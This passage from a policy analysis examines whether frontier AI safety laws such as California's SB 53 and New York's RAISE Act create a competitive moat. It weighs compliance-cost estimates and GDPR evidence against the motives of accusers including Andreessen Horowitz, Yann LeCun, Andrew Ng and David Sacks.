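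Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several chatbots to read an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a frontier developer. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about $100 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers in a privacy rule, the first year would cost between $107,000 and $281,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.06 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

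*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports three chatbots' estimates of the first-year hours needed to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule, which ranged from 280 to 1,140. The Commerce Department's own estimate was about 333 hours per company, which three business associations called far too low. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart admits that all such estimates are "heroic".

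Estimates for SB 53 are even scarcer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists the state's expenses, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules and possibly running a public computing cluster, but these don't help estimate what developers will pay.

The available figures suggest that the $5 million in the invented law is high for paperwork and testing, but they leave out delays and engineering. OpenAI said in 2026 that its new safeguards had slowed its research, and a few weeks' delay could cost a leading developer far more than it pays its auditors.

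Low compliance costs make a moat less harmful to rivals, but they also make it cheaper for the leader. The leader benefits from a moat when its gain from weakened rivals (G) exceeds its compliance cost (C) plus its added liability (L), or G > C + L. If a company has $10 billion in revenue and complying costs it $1 million, a tiny gain relative to revenue is enough, unless the law also adds much liability.

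Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that fixed compliance costs can entrench large companies. They also argue that the cost of training already pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. The Future Society's figures put the cost of building a model with 10²⁶ operations at about 1,400 times the cost of making it comply, so compliance adds little to the barrier at the frontier. If the law covered the smaller developers behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition, compliance could do more damage there.

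### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides the best evidence of how a costly digital rule affects competition. It applies to companies of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, so it shows what can happen when a rule has no revenue threshold.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the number of links between sites and suppliers was down 15 percent. Market concentration was up 17 percent because sites were more likely to keep the largest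 suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained the most.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Concentration there rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent above its original level at the end of the year. The Marketing Science Institute and a privacy economics programme at George Mason University funded the study. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same main results.

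The short-term result is convincing because the change was so abrupt. The later recovery is harder to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, and there was no comparable group of sites outside the law's reach to show how many they would have added without it. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have relaxed after seeing little enforcement.

Visitor numbers suggest a longer effect. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that the law hurt less popular websites more than popular ones. The increase in concentration was largest three to nine months after the law took effect and was still visible after 18 months. By contrast, Kollnig and colleagues' *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in the distribution of tracking companies across apps in Google's UK store. Google and Facebook dominated before and after,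 although some small specialists remained competitive. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), concluded that small firms were increasingly at a disadvantage, but it relied partly on the study by Johnson and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

The most alarming result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The state government of Baden-Württemberg funded some of the researchers.

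*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) offers a different explanation for the departures, which is that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the time. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps. Janßen and colleagues had pointed out that apps requesting sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to leave, but Google was also removing apps that took such data without a privacy policy, so that pattern fits both explanations. Developers outside Europe removed their apps at similar rates, which could mean either that the law's effects spread worldwide or that something else was the cause.

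The evidence for the fall in new apps is stronger, because entry also roughly halved in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot explain it. The fall in new apps also matters more for competition. The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3 percent of total usage, but the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. If success is hard to predict, a rule that discourages small experiments will also prevent some that would have grown into serious competitors.

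Palmer (2013), in *US tech giants criticised for lobbying against EU data privacy laws*, named Google, Yahoo and Amazon among the opponents of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that members of the European Parliament had copied companies' amendments word for word. Yet Google gained market share when the law took effect, at least for a while. A company's opposition to a rule is therefore good evidence of what it wants, but does little to show that the rule is harmless to competition. The same caution applies to SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed.

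Google's position later became more ambiguous. Vipra and Korinek note that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the GDPR as a template for AI regulation, and that some analysts attributed his support to the advantage the law gave large companies. But the digital omnibus also included proposals to weaken the GDPR, and campaign groups attribute the omnibus largely to those companies' lobbying, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. If the GDPR had been worth more to those companies than it cost them, they would have had good reason not to seek to weaken it.

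### How many developers the thresholds cover

Computing thresholds cover few companies today but will cover more as training gets cheaper. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two private developers with models above 10²⁵ operations, one of them unconfirmed. A year later, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that "a handful of companies" had models with systemic risk. The US Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

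Estimates of the number of models are more precise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how much computing power the industry will use, then divides it among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
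| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast counts models rather than companies. If each developer had five models above the EU threshold, the median forecast would mean 33 developers. The database behind the forecast leaves out many less prominent models, so the totals may be too low, but it also includes some models that will never go on sale in Europe or the United States.

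As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can reach the thresholds. Kumar and Manning use a projection in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of computing fell at the same rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $100 million now would cost about $22 million in three years. A well-funded start-up could afford that. In California and New York it would owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million, but the EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue condition. Europe therefore has the greatest risk that a threshold meant for leaders will gradually catch their smaller competitors, unless the Commission raises it.

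Cheaper training also changes which companies count as large developers. New York counts a company's gross revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a bank that trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations could owe the same duties as OpenAI. The bank could afford to comply, but it might buy OpenAI's model instead.

Legislators could set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule would exempt companies that are catching up, but it could also stop covering a model when another company trains a larger one, even though the first model is no safer than before.

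### Costs that reach exempt companies

Even with thresholds, some costs can reach smaller companies, because a covered developer may raise its prices. The effect should be slight. If a company with $10 billion in revenue passed on the whole $5 million, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on that company's models would pay $500 more.

Paperwork could be a bigger problem. A hospital or bank that buys AI software may start to demand safety plans and audit reports from every supplier, including those the law exempts. New York's law does not require this, because it excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the New York and California laws, unlike SB 1047, bind only model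 developers.

But customers can favour large suppliers even when no law requires it. After the GDPR, websites could choose which suppliers to drop, and they tended to keep the biggest. Start-ups that build on a covered model can partly reassure customers by showing them the safety framework that the model's developer has to publish. A start-up that trains its own small model has no such document, so it could lose sales to OpenAI or Google because of a law that doesn't apply to it. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

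The exemption is also less clear for companies that modify models. Davis Polk notes that New York's threshold, like California's, counts the original model's training as well as later fine-tuning, so the law could cover small companies that fine-tune models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Those with revenue below $500 million would still be exempt from the heaviest duties.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained instead that the bill burdened the frontier models start-ups use while favouring the "derivative" models of large companies. This is largely backwards, since small companies usually adapt frontier models that the largest companies train from scratch.

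Investors may also avoid start-ups that could one day face these rules. Encina Advisors argued that uncertainty about liability under SB 1047 would extend to start-ups, and Johnson and colleagues cite research linking the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in European technology companies. The fixed costs alone should not deter investors much. If a start-up has a 5 percent chance of passing $500 million in revenue, a rule that would cost it $5 million a year from then on has an expected cost of $250,000 a year. Liability is harder to price, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt the company. Fear of liability was more reasonable under SB 1047 than it is under SB 53, whose penalties are much smaller.

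Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint, because they can't recall a released model however much they spend. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that SB 1047's restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, CalChamber reported.

The bill's final text eased those restrictions, and SB 53 removed most of what remained. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in July 2025 that the new bill required developers only to disclose their plans for shutting a model down, not to keep the ability to do so. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the shutdown requirement among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 as enacted left out. An open-weight developer can test a model and publish a safety framework before release, and can report any incidents it later learns of. A law that required it to recall released models would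 again threaten the free models that start-ups use.

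## Who makes the moat accusation and what they lobbied for

The best-known accusations that AI companies want a moat come from a venture capital firm, a senior scientist at Meta, an AI entrepreneur and a White House adviser. Small start-ups seldom make the accusation, though they have good reasons to worry about compliance costs. Each of the four accusers had something to gain, in money or politics, if lawmakers believed the charge, so their requests to lawmakers deserve the same scrutiny as those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

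### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz published the fullest early version of the moat accusation on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to supporters of AI regulation. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

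Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 as an example. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, and those banks are now much larger. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference from a law's effect to the intent behind it.

Andreessen's definition of a bootlegger is also lopsided, because it covers people who profit from new restrictions but not people who profit from having none. This leaves out Andreessen himself, whose firm invests in AI companies and who sat on Meta's board at the time. By contrast, he described AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers". The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, remarked that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he grows richer as AI succeeds.

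He wanted almost no regulation of AI. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and start-ups should get neither obstacles nor help from government. Large companies should build as fast as they could, but without legal protection from competitors. He saw no need for new laws because every proposed misuse of AI he knew of was already a crime. This plan could have suited OpenAI and Google well, except that they would have lost any protection they had hoped for.

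Andreessen repeated the bootlegger comparison in July 2023 on a podcast sponsored by his firm, according to Fortune (2023). Another investor, Bill Gurley, made a similar charge that September.

A year later the firm turned the argument into a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July while California was considering SB 1047, that dominant companies "seek regulatory capture" to keep out start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, regardless of the politicians' views on other issues.

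Some of their complaints had more to do with investors than with competition. They objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would kill start-ups and the venture capital industry. They also objected that regulators were stopping large companies from buying start-ups. When Google buys a start-up, the investors get their money and Google loses a possible competitor. Such deals can reasonably be defended because the hope of a sale attracts investment to start-ups, but people mainly concerned about the power of large companies would at least hesitate over them.

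Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* replied that the firm was protecting its portfolio from officials who protect consumers. The article is a polemic, and its suggestion that many venture capitalists would prefer autocracy to accountability goes far beyond its evidence.

The line between start-ups and incumbents is not always clear. In their 2025 submission to the White House, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups and not from "Big Tech incumbents". That can only be true if OpenAI and Anthropic are start-ups, yet critics usually describe them as the incumbents trying to shut start-ups out.

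On 1 November 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint policy statement with Microsoft leaders Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked for regulation that focused on the misuse of AI and applied only where its benefits exceeded its costs. It also asked for legal protection for open-source models and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, which it called "the right to learn". None of the proposals would place a new duty on Microsoft, though a few would help small companies in particular, such as public pools of data and easier access to government contracts.

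Four months earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz had warned that incumbents use government against start-ups. Now they were lobbying alongside Microsoft, one of the world's largest incumbents and OpenAI's main investor. Their firm and Microsoft both wanted lighter rules, as Carpenter and Moss would expect.

The firm's response to laws that exempt start-ups is better evidence of its motives than its essays are. New York's RAISE Act largely exempts start-ups, yet the firm's founders helped fund the super PAC network that attacked Alex Bores, who helped write the law. They may have feared that legislators would later lower the law's revenue threshold, or that their own companies would grow past it. Still, someone who worried only about small companies had little reason to fight this law. A wish to avoid costs, including those that would fall on the firm's larger investments, explains its record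 better than concern for small companies does.

### LeCun, Ng and open models

Two eminent AI researchers made the accusation in October 2023. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote in a 29 October post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who warn of its dangers, were giving these companies ammunition, which is the role Yandle assigns to the Baptists.

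LeCun was treating three different positions as one. Altman had asked for licences, Amodei had asked for compulsory safety tests, and Hassabis's employer, Google, had opposed a new AI agency. LeCun also wrote that these three were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", but Meta spent far more on federal lobbying that year than Anthropic did. Meta was also lobbying European governments for lighter rules on open models in the AI Act.

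Meta had a clear commercial interest, because it was giving away its Llama models and a rule against releasing powerful open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Google. In an interview the same month, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun called the idea that only a few companies could be trusted with AI "incredibly arrogant" and warned that early regulation would strengthen the largest firms, a group that included Meta.

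LeCun made the charge again in November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used AI in a hacking campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut expressed alarm, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," as Fortune (2025) reported. He said they wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. But the attackers had used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model, so the incident would have been a weak pretext for restricting open models.

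LeCun's later conduct suggests he believes what he says. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he condemned the decision and compared it to banning the printing press. By then he had left Meta, and he was defending access to closed models from a company he had often attacked.

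LeCun was still criticising Anthropic in November 2026, when, as chair of a new company called AMI Labs, he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic answered that it had never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic's 2026 framework supports that answer, as it contains no ban on open models. However, it would make the most dangerous open models harder to release than closed models of equal ability, so LeCun's worry has some basis even though his accusation is exaggerated.

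That same October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman, told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear of human extinction, Business Insider reported. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

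Ng also stood to benefit, though less directly than Meta. The World Economic Forum (2023) introduced him as the founder of DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems, and he also ran a fund that starts AI companies. Both do better when anyone can use powerful models freely.

A few weeks later, Ng set out his case more carefully for a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He accepted that some people who warn of catastrophe are sincere. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can drive a blender or a weapon. He argued that legislators sensibly regulate weapons and medical devices but not the horsepower of motors.

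Ng supported some regulation. He asked Congress to require more transparency from the largest platforms and wanted duties to grow with the number of people an application reaches, partly because companies with many users can afford to comply. The revenue thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws follow similar reasoning, although those laws also set thresholds for computing power, which Ng considers a poor measure of danger.

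Ng also estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century. He guessed at the probability that a leading system goes wrong in this way, that other systems fail to stop it, and that it gains the means to kill everyone:

p = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million.

He called the calculation hypothetical, and its result depends almost entirely on the guessed probabilities. If each step had a 10 percent chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

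The estimate matters because the moat accusation often depends on how large the accuser thinks the risk is. A chief executive who talks about extinction probably has another motive if the danger is 1 in 10 million, but may simply be worried if it is 1 in 1,000. People who disagree about the risk will therefore interpret the same testimony differently, and evidence about lobbying cannot settle their disagreement. Ng's statement also suggested that making software flaws easier to find would favour defenders. That may still prove right, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which showed that AI hacking is a real danger.

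Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is sometimes grouped with these accusers, with little basis. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* reports that Huang and Nadella signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Huang opposed a slowdown in September 2026. Neither amounts to an accusation of regulatory capture. Nvidia does have an interest in free models, because a company gains when the products people use alongside its own become cheaper, and anyone who downloads a free model needs chips to run it.

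### David Sacks and Jack Clark

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also claimed the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

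Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, the most quoted in American AI policy, was a response to an essay rather than the text of a bill. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had shared the essay, in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 five weeks earlier, and Newsom had signed it, so Sacks was right that the company supported state regulation. But legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, and no single company could have been principally responsible for them. Clark himself had criticised New York's RAISE Act that June. SB 53 also spares nearly all start-ups the harm Sacks alleged.

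The accusation also served the administration's policy. Sacks wanted lighter regulation, and two months after his post Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Overriding such laws is easier to justify if one self-interested company appears to be behind them.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his reply that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. He said the disclosures Anthropic wanted were similar to product labels, and that he hoped to avoid a public reaction like the one against nuclear power.

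This was a rather weak defence against the charge of capture. Clark could have made a stronger one by pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold. His remark about nuclear power does reveal a commercial motive, since a frightened public might demand much harsher rules. But that motive gives a company reason to want mild regulation early, as the ceiling explanation predicts, and doesn't require keeping anyone out of the market.

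Amodei published a rebuttal within a week and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, so the defenders had interests too.

Sacks repeated the charge in 2026 while opposing government approval of models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarised his theory as a plan for rules that "only Anthropic can easily comply with". This claim is specific enough to check, but OpenAI and Google have safety programmes much like Anthropic's, so Sacks would need to name a rule that Anthropic could meet and they could not.

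### How the accusation works in a debate

An accusation of regulatory capture shifts attention from what a bill requires to who supports it. A legislator considering SB 53 might ask whether a start-up could afford to report an accident within 15 days. After hearing Sacks, the legislator may ask what Anthropic wants instead. That question is harder to answer, and answering it wouldn't show what the bill would cost a start-up.

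The accusation can also persuade people who would ignore an ordinary complaint about regulation. Few voters will care if a venture capital firm says that a safety law will cost its companies money, but if the firm says that Google wants the law, it may win over people who distrust Google and would normally favour regulation. Opponents of SB 1047 made this appeal even though Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill.

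When an industry that wants no rules complains that the rules are a product of capture, some writers on AI policy call this tactic "reverse regulatory capture." They recommend being equally suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and those that ask to be left alone.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues similarly questioned the sincerity of people who stood to gain from making the accusation, citing statements by Andreessen, LeCun and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. They offered no evidence beyond that interest that any of the three was insincere. The accusers' suspicion of Anthropic also rests on interest alone, which proves little in either case.

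The accusation fits some proposals much better than others.

| Proposal | Who alleged a moat or capture | What the leading developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of advanced models, 2023 | Andreessen, LeCun, Ng | OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it; Google opposed a new agency |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz and other opponents | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic was cautiously favourable |
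| State transparency laws, 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic endorsed SB 53; OpenAI asked to satisfy it through other agreements; a trade association of Google and Meta wanted changes |
| Government power to block models, 2026 | Sacks | Anthropic asked for it; OpenAI's June blueprint left it out |

The accusers had a good case in 2023, when OpenAI had the best model and was asking for licensing rules. They kept making the accusation after OpenAI began opposing such rules. The accusation is hard to disprove because they treat a large company's support for a bill as proof of regulatory capture and its opposition as a pretence.

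A little probability theory shows how much a listener should learn from the mere fact that someone makes the charge. Let M mean that a company really is seeking a moat, and A that a particular person accuses it of doing so. Then

odds of M after the accusation = odds of M before × P(A if M is true) / P(A if M is false).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company wants a moat (all figures here are invented). If an investor who dislikes regulation would make the accusation 95 percent of the time when it is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false, hearing it from that investor should raise the listener's estimate only to about 21 percent. If a scholar with no stake would make it 60 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, hearing it from the scholar should raise the estimate to 60 percent.

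The formula applies only to the fact that a person spoke. If the investor also produces a letter in which the company asks a senator to lower a threshold, that letter counts fully as evidence, no matter who found it. Likewise, a company's endorsement of a bill gives a listener little information if the company would have endorsed it anyway for the sake of its image.

### When interested accusers have a point

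Andreessen Horowitz had a financial reason to look for drafting errors in SB 1047. It found real ones, and legislators improved the bill by correcting several of them.

It also knows more than most legislators about how small companies work. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, worked at Facebook and later ran academic centres that often wrote about the burden of regulation on start-ups. He says in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that this burden was theoretical to him until he joined the firm, where some of the companies he works with might not have a general counsel, let alone a policy team. Such a company may have to pay an outside lawyer just to find out whether a law applies. A revenue threshold is easier to check than a computing-power threshold, especially if the company has fine-tuned a model that someone else trained.

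The leading developers have also given their critics material. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why the company no longer published details of its models. He thought open release would eventually become dangerous, but conceded that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023). He was talking about OpenAI's own secrets, not laws for other companies, but the remark shows safety and commercial reasons supporting the same decision, with the commercial one ahead. The same article quotes Altman telling senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but that "we still need them to comply with things".

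Some people make the accusation against their own apparent interest. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favoured could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). If he is right, his Anthropic shares should become more valuable, so his warning deserves more weight than a competitor's would. It deserves only somewhat more, because he also invests in other technology companies that might prefer less regulation.

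Others have no obvious commercial stake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that new technologies regularly cause panic and that legislators respond with hasty laws, which then protect established companies. In his account, this happens because a special rule brings large gains to a few companies, which lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Dickinson would rather leave AI to general laws on negligence, fraud and contract, which judges can apply to new cases.

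This argument is better than most accusations of capture because it would hold even if every executive were honest. But it depends on legislators writing rules that favour the largest companies, and the frontier laws passed so far place their main duties on those companies and exempt small ones. Dickinson's alternative, negligence law, would also not suit everyone who worries about a moat. It exposes developers to lawsuits, and liability was among the things opponents disliked most about SB 1047.

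### Critics who fear weak rules

Many academic critics of the AI industry also speak of capture, but they think companies capture regulation by weakening, delaying or ignoring it, which is nearly the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks mean.

The largest study of this kind is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, based on earlier research and press reports. They then marked each place where a mechanism appeared in 100 news articles. They used the first 25 articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to count how often each mechanism occurred.

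Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most frequent categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. The most common argument accompanying these mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation, and complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest were also frequent. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen warns against capture, but he also argues that restrictions would sacrifice enormous benefits and that America must beat China. On this view, he is using the industry's standard arguments against regulation.

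The numbers are less reliable than they look. Birhane and colleagues selected the articles, so the results do not show how common capture is in AI policy as a whole, which they say they did not try to measure. The annotators at first agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 articles, which suggests that the categories leave much to individual judgment. News stories are also limited evidence of lobbying. Birhane and colleagues cite research showing that reporters quote companies far more often than civil society groups, so the articles probably contain much of what companies say in public and little of what they ask for in private.

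Their definition of capture is also very broad, and includes companies that break copyright or privacy law or interpret it in contentious ways. That may be serious misconduct, but under Wei and colleagues' definition it is capture only if the companies also changed a policy. And an executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may be right about a particular rule.

Birhane and colleagues also tend to treat the industry as a single bloc. They describe one super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg, but Meta funds separate committees. They also write that President Trump banned state AI regulation by executive order, which he had no power to do. These errors do not overturn the study's main finding, which agrees with most of the lobbying record in showing that companies usually argue for fewer rules. But because the study groups Anthropic and Meta together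 as "Big AI", it cannot explain why they wanted different laws.

Dean Ball is harder to place in either camp. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he opposes a central regulator but doubts that technology firms often lobby for moats. Repeating the popular version of the accusation would have helped his case against central regulation, so his doubt about it carries some weight.

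Ball's own worry is that fixed thresholds in laws will eventually catch smaller companies, whatever anyone's motives. He would therefore prefer to regulate the leading companies themselves. Under his plan, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

This plan could favour large companies. In the moat condition, G > C + L, certification reduces a developer's liability (L) in return for a compliance cost (C). If certification cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay it, while a start-up with $5 million would probably go without and remain exposed to lawsuits. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, which should narrow the gap. Even so, a rule's effect on incumbents may not match its supporters' motives,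 whether they sincerely oppose capture or are companies acting in their own interest.

### Questions to ask about an accusation

A legislator or reader who hears a bill called an attempt at regulatory capture can check the claim without knowing anyone's private beliefs.

- Which duty in the bill would hurt smaller competitors, and does that duty apply to them? Andreessen Horowitz's letter on SB 1047 passed this test in some places and failed it in others.
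- What did the accused company ask legislators to change? A request to lower a threshold or delete an exemption for small firms supports the accusation. A request to raise the threshold counts against it.
- Does "capture" here mean that the rule is too strict for newcomers or too weak for the public? Evidence for one meaning is often evidence against the other.
- What does the accuser gain if the bill fails, and would the same person have opposed it anyway?
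- Has the accuser ever applied the principle when it was inconvenient? LeCun did when he defended access to Anthropic's models.
- Would the accuser accept the bill if it exempted small companies and open models below the frontier? Someone who says yes is worried about competition. Someone who says no has a different objection and should be asked to state it.
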